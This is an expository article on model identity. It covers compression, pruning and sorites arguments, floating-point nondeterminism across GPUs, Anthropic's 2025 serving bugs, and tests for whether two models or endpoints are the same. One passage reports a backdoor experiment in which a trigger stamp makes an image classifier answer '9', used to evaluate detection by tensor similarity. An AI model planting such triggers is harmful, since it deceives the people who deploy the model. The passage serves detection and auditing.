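LAMBADA is a test of predicting the last word of a passage. The maximum saving was 23.41%, or 131 million bytes, about 9,000 times what the exact search saved. The smaller model reached a saving of 20.82% at a divergence of 0.0103. Other compression programs gave similar savings on the same weights. The saving applies only to storage and downloads, because the decompressed weights use as much memory as before.

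At the 23.34% point, the compressed model and the original agreed on the top token 95.2% of the time on Wikipedia text and 95.4% on web text. Their scores on five tests differed by at most 0.49 percentage points. A milder search on the 135-million-parameter model dropped at most one bit and saved 6.16%, with a divergence of about 0.002 and top-token agreement of 97.3% on Wikipedia text and 97.1% on web text.

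Even at 95% agreement, most long replies can differ. If each token had an independent 95.3% chance of matching, two replies of 100 tokens would be identical less than 1% of the time. The real figure could be higher, since models often assign higher probabilities to their own text than to Wikipedia's. Either way, the large savings came from tolerating differences that show up in ordinary use, while requiring exactly the same function saved almost nothing.

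### From a working model to an empty one

Suppose someone sets the weights of Llama 3.1 405B to zero one at a time, starting with the smallest. It is hard to believe that zeroing a single weight out of 405 billion turns one model into another. But if no single step does, then no number of steps does, and the final network is still Llama 3.1 405B, even though all its weights are zero and it gives every possible next token the same probability.

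Arguments of this form are called *sorites* arguments, after the Greek word for a heap. Removing one grain never seems to turn a heap of sand into something else, yet eventually no sand is left. The argument about models would also imply that all models with the same architecture are the same model. Any two of them can be reduced to the same zeros, so one could follow the changes from the first model to the zeros, then reverse the changes that reduced the second.

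The small network goes through the same series in six steps. Its output for (1, 1) starts at 24, then becomes 28, 23, 15, 0, 0 and 0. The changes here are too large to make the argument tempting, but they show that damage need not grow steadily. The second deletion brings the output closer to its original value, and the last two don't change the function because the network already gives zero for every input.

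Suppose we limit the total change by counting two networks as the same model if they give different answers to at most 5% of a fixed set of questions. The empty network would then fail a direct comparison with Llama, but the 5% limit can't serve as an identity condition because it isn't transitive. If A and B give different answers to questions 1 to 3 out of 100, and B and C to questions 4 to 6, both pairs pass. But A and C give different answers to all six questions, so they fail.

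Differences don't always accumulate like this. If B and C also disagreed about questions 1 to 3, C might give A's answers again. But an identity condition has to work in every case. A limit on KL divergence can also give different results depending on the order of comparison. If two models assign the probabilities (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) and (0.8, 0.15, 0.05), the divergence is about 0.051 in one direction and 0.071 in the other, so with a limit of 0.06 the first model would match the second but not the other way around.

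One could accept that sameness of models isn't transitive. Such a relation may be useful, but it isn't identity, because giving up transitivity means giving up Leibniz's law. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Relative Identity* notes, transitivity follows from that law. If B is C, then whatever is true of B is true of C. So if A is identical to B, A must also be identical to C.

### Drawing a line

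Another response is to draw a line somewhere in the series and count only the networks before it as Llama. This gives a proper equivalence relation, but the two networks next to the line then count as different models, even though they differ by one weight and may never differ in any answer that anyone sees.

The line would be less arbitrary if models broke down at a definite point. *Understanding Performance Collapse in Layer-Pruned Large Language Models via Decision Representation Transitions* (2026) found something like this. Performance held up when some layers were removed, then collapsed when pruning reached the early layers, where a model doesn't yet distinguish the right answer from the others. But a layer contains a huge number of weights, so a sudden drop after removing one more layer doesn't show that removing one more weight would ever cause one.

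The point at which performance drops also depends on the test. Removing half of Qwen3-8B's weights had little effect on its written answers in English, but a larger effect on those in Swahili. In *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026), removing eight attention layers from Qwen-3 4B lowered its accuracy on film reviews by 13 percentage points, but removing 16 lowered it by less than 4. Under a rule that allows a drop of up to 5 points, the version with 16 layers removed would count as the same model as the original, but the version with eight removed would not.

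### The nearest equivalence relation

Williamson proposed a more systematic approach. If the relation we want to use as an identity condition isn't transitive, we can replace it with the closest transitive relation. In *Closer*, De Clercq and Horsten (2005) describe Williamson's two ways of doing this and add their own.

An approximation *from above* counts more pairs as the same until the relation is transitive. For A, B and C, this means adding the pair A and C. There is always exactly one smallest set of pairs to add, but adding it means accepting the sorites argument. In De Clercq and Horsten's example of colors that look the same, a series of shades, each indistinguishable from the next, links orange to yellow and every other color, so there would be only one color. Similarly, any tolerance wide enough to allow each step of the pruning series would leave only one model per architecture.

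Working *from below* means counting fewer pairs as the same. Two networks that differ by more than 5% then never count as the same model, but some that differ by less have to be separated. There is often more than one way to do this. One could group A with B and leave C on its own, or group B with C and leave A on its own, and the 5% limit doesn't favor either grouping.

De Clercq and Horsten suggest allowing both kinds of correction, adding pairs and removing them, and choosing the grouping that needs the fewest. Suppose that among five networks, a to e, the pairs within the 5% limit are ac, ad, bc, bd, cd and de. Putting all five together adds four pairs. If pairs can only be removed, the best grouping keeps b, c and d together and loses three pairs. Grouping a, b, c and d and leaving e on its own takes two corrections, adding ab and removing de. But a and b then count as the same model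 although they differ by more than 5%.

This doesn't always give a unique answer either, and the best grouping can be extremely hard to compute for large collections. A more serious problem for models is that the grouping depends on which other networks are in the collection. Suppose 12 copies are in a row, and any two differ by 1% for each step between them. If we work from below and use as few groups as possible, the only solution is to group the first six together and the last six together. Adding a thirteenth copy at the end makes three groups necessary, and there are many ways to form them. Some of these separate the first copy from the second, although the two counted as the same model before. Publishing one file could then make two others stop being the same model, which would be odd.

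### Vague boundaries and degrees

When several groupings are equally good, De Clercq and Horsten describe two ways to interpret the tie. The first is that one grouping is correct but we can't find out which. This preserves ordinary logic, but people's use of the word "model" doesn't determine which of 405 billion deletions ends Llama, and it is hard to see what else could.

Or perhaps there is no fact about which of the best groupings is correct. Two networks are then definitely the same model if every best grouping puts them together, and definitely different if every one separates them. Otherwise, it is indeterminate whether they are the same. If we work from below, A and C are definitely different, but it is indeterminate whether B is the same model as A or as C. This treats "same model" like "heap", which seems right, since people never needed to define it precisely. It also blocks the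 sorites argument, because every way of drawing the line makes some deletion the last one that Llama survives. Awkwardly, this means that there is a last deletion that Llama survives, although it is not true of any particular deletion that it is the last one. A regulator who has to decide whether a company needs new paperwork also gets no answer in borderline cases.

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit considered similar puzzles about people. He argued that what matters in survival is psychological connections such as memory and intention, rather than identity, and that these connections can hold to a greater or lesser degree. If we treat models the same way, we can report how similar a pruned network is to Llama instead of asking whether it is still Llama. The series then poses no puzzle, because similarity can decrease gradually without ending at any particular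 step.

A degree of similarity is often all that an engineer needs, but the degree depends on what is measured. Deleting six layers of Laya changed 0.9% of its decisions on questions like those in its training and 9.1% on public test questions, where its accuracy was close to guessing. The deletion also made the model's stated confidence much less reliable, though one simple adjustment fixed most of that. Degrees also don't help a customer count how many different models a provider offers, because counting requires deciding whether two versions are the same model or not.

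### Measuring everything against one original

Koike-Akino's search avoided the sorites problem by comparing each changed model with the original, so a long series of tiny changes could not add up to a difference larger than the limit. With a limit of 5%, B would qualify as a copy of A but C would not, however small the step from B to C.

Being within 5% of A works better as a condition for being an acceptable *version* of A, the term that also suited quantized copies, than as a condition for being the same model as A. Two copies could each differ from A by 5%, on different questions, and so differ from each other by 10%. If both were the same model as A, they would also have to be the same model as each other, despite exceeding the 5% limit. This problem doesn't arise with versions, because two versions of A don't have to be versions of each other.

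This approach requires choosing which network is the original. If B were the original, both A and C would qualify. The released weights are the obvious choice for a customer, but a company that releases a small update every month has to decide whether to compare each one with last month's weights or with the first release. With a limit of 5% and monthly changes of up to 3%, comparing with last month's weights would let the model change almost completely within a few years without failing the test.

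## Identical weights on different hardware

Quantization, pruning and updates change a model's weights, but its outputs can also change when the weights are identical, bit for bit. This is easiest to see with *greedy decoding*, where the software always picks the most probable next token. The same prompt often produces different text even though nothing is chosen at random.

### Adding numbers in a different order

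As the earlier example of 256, 1 and −256 showed, rounding after every addition can make a total depend on the order. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* gives an example in ordinary 64-bit arithmetic:

(0.1 + 1e20) − 1e20 = 0

0.1 + (1e20 − 1e20) = 0.1

where 1e20 is a 1 followed by 20 zeros. The 0.1 survives only if the two large numbers cancel first. Thinking Machines added up a list of eight numbers in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals, although the exact total was zero.

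Each hidden unit in the small network adds two products, while a unit in a language model adds thousands, which can be added in many different orders.

### Batch size, chip type and number of chips

Most language models run on GPUs, chips with many cores that work at the same time. Some GPU programs add the cores' results in whatever order the cores finish. Thinking Machines points out that the forward pass of a language model rarely needs such programs, though people often assume it uses them. Repeating one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU gave exactly the same result each time.

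The main cause is the number of other people using the server. Servers process several requests together in a *batch*, and the software divides the work differently for different batch sizes. *CoRun* (2026) illustrates this with a row of four numbers, a, b, c and d. In a large batch, each core can add a whole row alone, for instance as ((a + b) + c) + d. With only one request, most cores would be idle, so the software may split the row between two of them and compute (a + b) + (c + d). If the numbers are 256, 1, 1 and 1, and the machine rounds every sum to BFloat16, the first order gives 256 and the second gives 258. The exact total is 259. Real machines usually round less coarsely than this.

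Cankaya (2026) found in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* that the number of requests in a batch could change a model's probabilities, but the content of the other requests never did.

The results can also depend on the type of chip. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, tested a common rule for dividing up sums on three NVIDIA GPUs. For the same matrix multiplication, the rule split each sum into 2 parts on an A100, 8 on an L40S and 16 on an H100, because these chips have different numbers of cores. Tensor cores, the GPU circuits that multiply small matrices, also add numbers in an order that varies between chip generations. The exponentials in softmax can differ slightly too, because IEEE 754, the international standard for floating-point arithmetic, fixes the results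 of basic operations such as addition but lets chipmakers approximate exponentials.

If a model is too large for one chip, engineers can split each matrix across several. Each chip adds up its own share before the chips combine their totals, so two chips group the numbers differently from four. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) reports that this difference in grouping can change the text even with greedy decoding. Giving each chip several whole layers avoids the problem, because the chips then only pass on finished results. Cankaya ran Mistral Small 3 this way on one, two and four GPUs and got identical outputs.

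Cankaya also found that chips of the same type are interchangeable. A100s rented from two companies gave identical outputs with the same software and settings. The only randomness came from a routine, used for certain quantized models, that added results in the order they arrived.

### How the texts diverge

These rounding differences usually have no visible effect, because one token is clearly the most probable. They matter when two tokens are nearly tied. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which one run assigned "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. Another run, with the same weights and the same text so far, assigned "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%, so greedy decoding chose a different word in each run. Each chosen token becomes part of the input for the next, so the two texts could then diverge completely.

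Thinking Machines gave Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times with greedy decoding and got 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 texts had the same first 102 tokens. They first differed at Feynman's birthplace, which 992 gave as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". When Thinking Machines switched to routines whose order of addition doesn't depend on batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical.

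Cooper and colleagues worked out how often such flips should occur. They define the *margin* as the difference between the natural logarithms of the two highest token probabilities. A margin of 0.1 means the leading token is about 10% more probable than the runner-up. About 1% of the positions they examined had a margin below 0.1, and about 1 in 10,000 had one below 0.001. For small x, the share of positions with a margin below x was roughly ρx, with ρ between 0.06 and 0.17.

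If changing the chip shifts the margin by s, the chance of a flip is about ρs/2, because only half of the shifts favor the runner-up. With ordinary 16-bit arithmetic, the median shift was 0.063. Taking ρ = 0.1, this gives a chance of about 0.3% per token, and the chance of at least one flip in 1,000 tokens is

1 − (1 − 0.00315)^1000 ≈ 96%.

With 32-bit arithmetic, the median shift between two of the chips was only 0.000018, which lowers the chance of a flip to about 0.1%. Greater precision makes flips proportionally rarer but never rules them out.

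In Cooper and colleagues' tests with 16-bit arithmetic, between 31% and 100% of problems, depending on the model and the test, got a different text on at least one of the three types of GPU. Such differences don't always come from the hardware. Llama 3.2's prompt template includes the date, so tests that ran past midnight used different prompts. Until they held the date constant, this alone caused up to 37.6% of texts to diverge where none would have otherwise.

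### Twelve setups, one set of weights

Yuan and colleagues ran four models on every combination of two types of GPU (L40S and A100), two numbers of GPUs (2 and 4) and three batch sizes (8, 16 and 32), 12 setups in all. They used greedy decoding and 16-bit arithmetic. On AIME 2024, a set of competition mathematics problems, the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the setups, which they describe as a variation of up to 9%. The best and worst setups must therefore have been at least 17 points apart.

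The variation is large partly because AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, each worth 3.3 points. On a set of 500 problems, the same model's standard deviation was 1.04 points. The model also writes long chains of reasoning, which give its outputs many chances to diverge. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct writes much shorter answers, and its standard deviation on AIME was 1.71 points.

The hardware seems to affect which answer the model writes, but probably not how good its answers are on average. When Yuan and colleagues let the model choose tokens at random and averaged 64 attempts at each AIME problem, the standard deviation across six setups was only 0.37 points. It was higher, at 0.74, with 32-bit arithmetic, so even the remaining variation may have come from the random choices.

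### What the remedies cost

One remedy is to do all the calculations in 32 bits. Yuan and colleagues found that this made the accuracy on AIME the same in every setup, but it doubled the memory and time needed. They also developed LayerCast, which stores the weights in 16 bits and converts each matrix to 32 bits just before using it. It needs 34% less memory than full 32-bit computation, and fewer than 3.4% of its answers diverged.

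*Batch-invariant* routines keep the order of addition the same for every batch size, so they can't always use the fastest method. In a test by Thinking Machines, a server took 26 seconds to generate 1,000 short replies with its normal routines and 55 seconds with batch-invariant ones, or 42 after some improvements. *IsoMoE* (2026) cites a slowdown of up to 52% for Llama 3 models in SGLang, a widely used program for running models.

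The slowdown from making answers repeatable seems to be shrinking. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a Chinese model, describes batch-invariant routines with minimal overhead, and *Detent* (2026) presents a system that runs at close to normal speed. *LLM-42* (2026) instead describes a system that generates text the fast way, checks it against a calculation with a fixed order, and goes back if the two disagree. The check slows only the requests that need repeatable answers.

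None of these batch-invariant methods makes different types of chip produce identical results. ReproFuse, a system that Cooper and colleagues presented in September 2026, does this for a model's linear layers, which multiply their inputs by matrices of weights and account for most of the computation. It avoids tensor cores and uses only operations whose results IEEE 754 specifies exactly, in an order that depends only on the sizes of the matrices. The linear layers' outputs were bit-identical on the A100, L40S and H100, GPUs from three generations.

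ReproFuse ran 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as LayerCast. Avoiding tensor cores still slows it down. A typical matrix multiplication took 2.4 times as long as on tensor cores when generating text and 5.6 times as long when processing a prompt. ReproFuse also doesn't cover the attention calculation. In one test, this caused one token out of 381,426 to differ, because two candidates were exactly tied on the H100 but not on the other chips. The final answer was the same.

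Someone who only needs to check a reply afterward can let the order vary and record it. According to Cankaya, it is enough to record the chip type, the exact weights, the software, the division of work among chips and the batch size at each step. A program on an ordinary processor could then reproduce the GPU's results for Qwen3-4B bit for bit. Keeping this record adds almost no overhead for the provider, but it doesn't make two users' replies match.

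### When small differences ruin training

Rounding differences can harm *reinforcement learning*, where a model writes answers and training makes the rewarded ones more probable. Developers often use one program to write the answers and another to update the weights. Both programs load the same weights, but because of rounding differences they assign slightly different probabilities to the same text.

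*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) tested the effect by building an answer-generating program that matched the training program bit for bit. It compared two training runs of Qwen3-30B-A3B that differed only in whether the two programs matched. The training reward reached 0.574 and then fell to 0.255 with the usual program, but rose to 0.753 with the matching one.

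An update can make a rewarded token more probable in the training program but less probable in the program that writes the answers. In a test with a smaller model, 17.3% of the changes in token probabilities went in the wrong direction, compared with none when the programs matched. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the program that writes the answers as "a biased copy of the trainer", even though both have the same weights.

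### Three faults on Anthropic's servers

Software faults can also change the outputs of unchanged weights. In August and early September 2025, many users complained that Claude's answers had become worse. Anthropic runs Claude on NVIDIA GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (McAllister, 2025) traces the problem to three faults in the company's infrastructure.

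The first fault sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers that Anthropic had set up for much longer inputs. It affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first and 16% in the worst hour. The second fault, a wrong setting on the TPU servers, occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear, so some English answers contained Thai or Chinese characters.

The third fault was a bug in a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for a chip. Before choosing a token, Claude's software discards all but the most probable candidates. To save time, Anthropic used an approximate method that could make mistakes about the least probable tokens. On TPUs, the compiler bug sometimes caused this method to drop the most probable token. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025) reports that the problem affected some requests to Claude Haiku 3.5 and Sonnet 4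 from August 26 to September 5, and that it also affected Opus 3.

The bug was hard to find because it came and went with unrelated details, such as whether debugging tools were on. Anthropic eventually switched to an exact method and did more of the calculation in 32 bits, which was slightly less efficient. Its usual evaluations had missed the decline, partly because, it said, "Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

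OpenAI investigated similar complaints about its programming tool Codex. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that tests on each type of hardware found slight performance problems on some older machines, which OpenAI then stopped using. But complaints alone don't show what has changed. Three changes to the product around the model caused the problems that Claude Code users complained about in spring 2026, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026).

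### Which function is the model?

If a model is the function that its weights define in exact arithmetic, it is the same model on any chip. Everyone who used Claude Haiku 3.5 in August 2025 used the same model, whether or not the compiler bug affected them. The drawback of this definition is that no machine computes that function. Every benchmark score and conversation comes from a rounded calculation, and so did the outputs that guided the model's training.

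If a model is instead the function as executed, then it is what people directly test and use. But this definition counts too many models. Yuan and colleagues' 12 setups could be 12 different models, although not every server would be a separate one, since Cankaya's matching chips gave identical outputs. Because batch size also affects the function, a single server could switch to another model mid-sentence when somebody else's request finished. And if a routine adds results in the order they arrive, the server doesn't compute a single function, because the same input can give different outputs.

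It seems better to distinguish a model from its executions. A pianist who hits a wrong note has still played the sonata. Similarly, a server can execute a model more or less correctly, and a faulty execution is still an execution of that model. Comparing each execution with one standard also avoids the transitivity problem, as it does for versions of a model.

### Who sets the standard?

Exact arithmetic is the most neutral standard. Engineers can approximate it with a 64-bit calculation and measure how far a run departs from it, but they still have to decide how large a departure is acceptable.

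IEEE 754 is more practical, but it doesn't specify the order of addition. Depending on the order, a machine that rounds correctly at each step can get either 256 or 258 when it adds 256, 1, 1 and 1 in BFloat16. Fixing the order makes results match across machines but doesn't make them more accurate. For example, ReproFuse and LayerCast have errors of about the same size, although only ReproFuse fixes the order.

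Engineers often compare their software with a *reference implementation*, a version of the model's code that they trust. *MoE Numeric Parity* (2026) describes a new implementation of Qwen3.5-MoE that closely matched Hugging Face's version on text (estimated divergence 0.005) but not on images (0.296). The mismatch came only from differences in when the software rounded numbers and the order in which it added them, but the engineers treated it as a bug. The same kind of difference can count as noise or as a fault, depending on its size and on which implementation is the reference.

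Default settings can also easily lead an engineer to believe that a model is running in 32 bits when it isn't. Cooper and colleagues found that their programming tool used a less precise format, TF32, unless they requested full 32-bit arithmetic for each multiplication. Turning TF32 off in PyTorch, the software library they were using, had no effect on this tool.

The developer seems best placed to choose the standard, because it trained and tested the weights with a particular way of executing them. DeepSeek designed its V4 routines so that training and later use match bit for bit, which is an unusually precise standard. For most other models, the developer would have to specify the precision of each step and an acceptable range of error. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes Anthropic on its "strict equivalence standards" for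 its three types of chip. These aim to give users answers of the same quality on every platform, which is a much looser requirement than identical outputs.

### Noise, a fault and a deliberate change

Ordinary rounding noise should count as correct execution for most purposes. "Queens, New York" and "New York City" are both correct answers for Feynman's birthplace, and neither server malfunctioned. The tolerance for this noise has to apply to the probabilities rather than the text, because a tiny difference in probability can lead to completely different text. It also has to depend on the use, since a mismatch that nobody would notice in a chatbot can ruin reinforcement learning. A developer may reasonably require bit-identical results there.

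The compiler bug was a fault because the software broke a rule. The approximate method could make mistakes about the least probable tokens, but it was never meant to drop the most probable one. Such a fault can still have a small average effect if it affects few tokens, and Anthropic's evaluations missed this one. Rounding noise, by contrast, comes from choices that the standard leaves open, such as the order of addition. The distinction between a model and its executions also makes sense of the repair. When Anthropic fixed the bug, it went back to executing the same model properly rather than replacing it with another.

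However, this fault was arguably outside the model. If the model is the mapping from text to probabilities, choosing a token is a separate step, and a fault in that step doesn't affect the model's execution. The wrong setting that produced Thai and Chinese characters is a clearer case of faulty execution, because it changed the probabilities.

A deliberate change of precision is harder to classify. Suppose a provider starts doing a model's calculations in 8 bits instead of 16 to save money. The software does what the provider wants, so if the provider sets the standard, this is correct execution of the same model. But if the developer sets the standard and specified 16 bits, the provider is executing the model incorrectly, even if few customers notice. Cankaya found that number formats and precision affect outputs more than chip type or batch size, so it would be odd to dismiss the change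 as ordinary noise.

A provider that raises the precision from 16 to 32 bits brings the outputs closer to exact arithmetic but may take them further from what the developer tested. Calling this a fault would be strange, so a sensible standard would set a minimum precision and allow anything above it. Reinforcement learning is an exception, because the program that generates outputs has to match the one that trains the model on them, and extra precision in only one may not help.

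## Testing whether two models are the same

How someone can check whether a provider meets a given standard depends on what they have access to. Someone with both sets of weights can compare the numbers directly. Most customers receive only text and have to infer from it which model wrote it.

### Comparing weights position by position

Decoding both files and comparing them number by number settles whether the weights are the same.

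Comparing weights directly works less well as a measure of how similar two models are. A common measure is *cosine similarity*, which is the sum of the products of the numbers at matching positions, divided by the product of the two lists' norms. It equals 1 if one list is a positive multiple of the other. Changing the 5 in the small network to a 6 changes its function, but the cosine similarity with the original is still 0.996. The swapped network computes the same function as the original, yet their cosine similarity is only 0.68.

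### Aligning the neurons first

One remedy is to match the units before comparing the weights. This involves computing the cosine similarity of incoming weights for every pair of units, one from each network, and choosing the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. In the small network, h1 has incoming weights (2, −1) and h2 has (1, 3). Their cosine similarity is about −0.14, while each has a similarity of 1 with its counterpart in the swapped network. The pairing therefore undoes the swap, and the reordered lists match exactly.

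In deeper networks, reordering one layer also reorders the incoming weights of the next, so the layers can't be aligned independently. An exact reordered copy can still be aligned easily by starting at the first layer and working upward. If the two networks are only similar, a search can find a poor alignment that makes them look more different than they are.

Engineers developed alignment mainly for merging networks. Git Re-Basin, an early method, aligns the neurons of two separately trained networks so that their weights can be averaged. *Model Merging*, a doctoral thesis (Crisostomi, 2026), extends the idea to more than two networks, where matches made pair by pair can be inconsistent. Neuron 1 of network A might match neuron 2 of B, which matches neuron 2 of C, which matches neuron 2 of A instead of neuron 1. Crisostomi's method avoids this by aligning every network to one shared ordering,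 without using any of the networks as the reference.

Aligning two networks shows that they are the same up to reordering only if their weights match afterward, because any two networks of the same shape have a best alignment, even if they are unrelated. A successful merge shows that averaging their weights produces a working network, which is useful to an engineer, but it doesn't show that the two original networks compute the same function.

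### Comparing functions through the weights

Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues want a measure that doesn't depend on sample data, ignores changes to the weights that preserve the function, and is practical for large networks. Their solution, *tensor similarity*, requires a special kind of network in which units multiply weighted sums together instead of applying something like ReLU. For example, a unit might compute

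(x1 + 2x2)(3x1 + x2) = 3x1² + 7x1x2 + 2x2².

Doubling one sum and halving the other changes the weights but not the coefficients on the right. Two such polynomials agree for every input exactly when their coefficients match. The coefficients form a symmetric table, [3 3.5; 3.5 2], with the 7 split equally between x1x2 and x2x1. Tensor similarity is the cosine similarity of two such tables. For (x1 + 2x2)², the table is [1 2; 2 4], and its similarity to the first table is 25/√(37.5 × 25) ≈ 0.82. A deep network's table would be far too large to write out, but the method gets the same result by working through the layers one at a time.

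The similarity is 1 if and only if one function is a positive multiple of the other. Scores below 1 are harder to interpret. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues weight the entries so that the score reflects how similar the outputs would be for random inputs drawn from a bell curve, but real images aren't distributed that way.

They tested the measure on a *backdoor*, a hidden behavior that only a particular trigger sets off. While training a network to read house numbers, they stamped a small black diamond on 10% of the images and labeled those images "9". The network learned to answer "9" to 96% of stamped images, and its accuracy on ordinary test images was 81%. They then measured how much less similar checkpoints from before and after the backdoor were to each other than to checkpoints from their own group:

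| Measure | Difference in similarity |
|---|---|
| Outputs on ordinary images | 0.09 |
| Outputs on stamped images | 0.62 |
| Cosine similarity of the weights | 0.15 |
| Tensor similarity | 0.24 |
| Tensor similarity, output for "9" only | 0.43 |

Comparing outputs on stamped images worked best, but an auditor would have to find the trigger first. Tensor similarity detected the change without the trigger.

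The restriction to multiplying networks excludes models that use ReLU, GELU or ordinary softmax attention, which is nearly every model in use. The largest language model in the experiments had two attention layers.

### Testing for a shared origin

In *Independence Tests for Language Models*, Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) test for lineage instead. Their *null hypothesis*, the assumption that the test tries to reject, is that the two sets of weights are statistically independent, which they are if training started from separately chosen random weights. Such models count as independent even if they were trained on the same data or one was trained to imitate the other's outputs.

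The test uses the fact that the order of hidden units is arbitrary:

1. Measure how similar the weights of A and B are, position by position.
2. Shuffle A's hidden units at random and measure again. Repeat this 99 times.
3. Check how the original similarity ranks among the 100 results.

Training with a standard optimizer treats all hidden units alike, so every ordering of A's units was equally likely to come out of its training. If B was trained independently of A, the actual ordering should match B no better than a shuffled one. If it matches B better than all 99 shuffles do, the *p-value* is 0.01, meaning that independent models would give such a result only 1% of the time. If B descends from A, its units are probably still in A's order, because fine-tuning doesn't reorder them. The p-value is valid however B was trained, so A's developer doesn't have to trust B's developer.

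Getting much smaller p-values this way would take a huge number of shuffles. A faster version aligns A's units with B's, as described above, and uses a rank correlation to check whether units early in A's order tend to be paired with units early in B's. It then combines the results from all layers.

Zhu and colleagues tried this on 21 models with the architecture of Llama 7B, which form 210 pairs. In all 69 pairs with a shared origin, the p-value was practically zero. One of these models, Llemma, had been trained on a further 750 billion tokens, more than a third of the number used to train Llama 2. The faster tests gave p-values between 0.16 and 0.88 for the independent models compared with Llama 2. Zhu and colleagues also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, was not independent of Llama 2 70B.

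Comparing outputs would have given the wrong answer about which model was derived from Llama 2. CodeLlama was fine-tuned from Llama 2, while Meta trained the first Llama separately, yet the first Llama's next-token probabilities were closer to Llama 2's than CodeLlama's were.

The basic test is easy to fool because shuffling a fine-tuned model's hidden units removes the evidence it relies on without changing the model's function. Zhu and colleagues therefore developed a second test for networks with gated units such as SwiGLU. It aligns A's gates with B's gates, separately aligns A's linear sums with B's, and checks whether the two alignments agree. Shuffling the units changes both alignments in the same way, so they still agree if the models are related.

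This version has no proof that its p-values are exact, but on 141 independent pairs they were spread roughly evenly between 0 and 1, as they should be. It also withstood a fairly strong attack, in which Zhu and colleagues took a fine-tuned version of Llama 2 and retrained its feed-forward layers from scratch, one at a time and at twice the width. The test still linked each retrained layer to the original. It also works for pruned models, and identified the layers of Llama 3.1 8B that Meta had probably used to build the smaller Llama 3.2 3B.

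Neither test shows whether B descends from A, A from B, or both from a third model. A positive result also can't by itself make two networks the same model, because A can share an origin with B, and B with C, without A sharing one with C.

### Comparing samples of text

An auditor who doesn't have the weights of the model behind an *endpoint* (an address to which customers send requests) can only compare replies. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) treats this as a standard statistical problem. The auditor sends the same prompts to the endpoint and to a trusted copy of the model, collects several replies to each prompt, and tests whether both sets of replies could come from the same distribution.

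Their statistic compares replies position by position and counts matches. It is

(average matches between two trusted replies) + (average matches between two endpoint replies) − 2 × (average matches between one of each).

Suppose every reply is either "red" or "blue", and the trusted model writes "red" 80% of the time while the endpoint writes it 60% of the time. Two trusted replies match with probability 0.68, two endpoint replies match with probability 0.52, and a trusted reply matches an endpoint reply with probability 0.56. The statistic is 0.68 + 0.52 − 2 × 0.56 = 0.08. If the distributions were the same, it would be zero apart from sampling noise. The auditor can estimate that noise by comparing the trusted model with itself many times.

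The statistic can also be zero when the distributions differ. For example, one model might write "red red" or "blue blue" with equal probability, and the other "red blue" or "blue red" with equal probability. Each word is "red" half the time in both models, so two replies match in one position on average, whether they come from the same model or different ones. The statistic is therefore zero, even though the models never give the same reply. Gao and colleagues accept this because tests that can detect every difference need far more replies.

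With 25 prompts and an average of ten replies to each, the test had a median *power* (the probability of detecting a real difference) of 77.4% against quantization and watermarking, which adds a hidden statistical signal to text. It was much weaker at telling 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones, but surprisingly good at detecting fine-tuning. After a model had been fine-tuned on computer code for 42 steps, the test detected a change in how the model continued Wikipedia articles more than half the time.

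In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues audited 31 commercial endpoints for four Llama models, at less than a dollar per audit, and flagged 11 of them. One of Perplexity's endpoints differed from the advertised Llama model about as much as that model differed from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo.

These results show that the replies differed, but not why. Miao and colleagues audit endpoints by comparing how often they choose each option in simple multiple-choice prompts. They point out that such an audit can't distinguish a different model from the same model with a hidden prompt, a search tool or other changes around it. In their experiments, an endpoint sometimes failed the audit when only its settings had changed.

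Gao and colleagues had partly allowed for this by flagging an endpoint only if it differed from both the 32-bit and the 16-bit version of the model. An endpoint serving either version counted as honest, so their null hypothesis was already a set, though of only two versions.

### A larger set of honest configurations

*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) makes that set much larger. Its null hypothesis is that *some* legitimate configuration of the advertised model produced the replies. The test is meant to catch a provider that sends only some requests to a cheaper model, without accusing one that runs the right model with unusual settings.

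The first step is to score how surprising each reply is for the advertised model, which the auditor runs locally. The *surprisal* s of a token is minus the logarithm of its probability. If H is the average surprisal that the model would expect at that position, and V is the variance, the score is

z = Σ(s − H) / √ΣV,

with both sums running over all tokens in the reply. Suppose that at each of ten positions, the model gives one token a probability of 90% and another 10%. On average it would choose the rarer token once. A reply that contains four of the rarer tokens has a score of about 3.2.

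The second step adjusts for the provider's settings. Many providers change the *temperature*, which makes unlikely tokens more or less probable. At a temperature of 1.5, the same reply scores only 1.7. API-TAIL picks the temperature between 0.3 and 1.8 at which the scores of all the replies add up to roughly zero. A setting that makes every reply a bit more surprising then has little effect on the scores. But if another model wrote one reply in ten, the chosen temperature barely changes, and those replies can still stand out.

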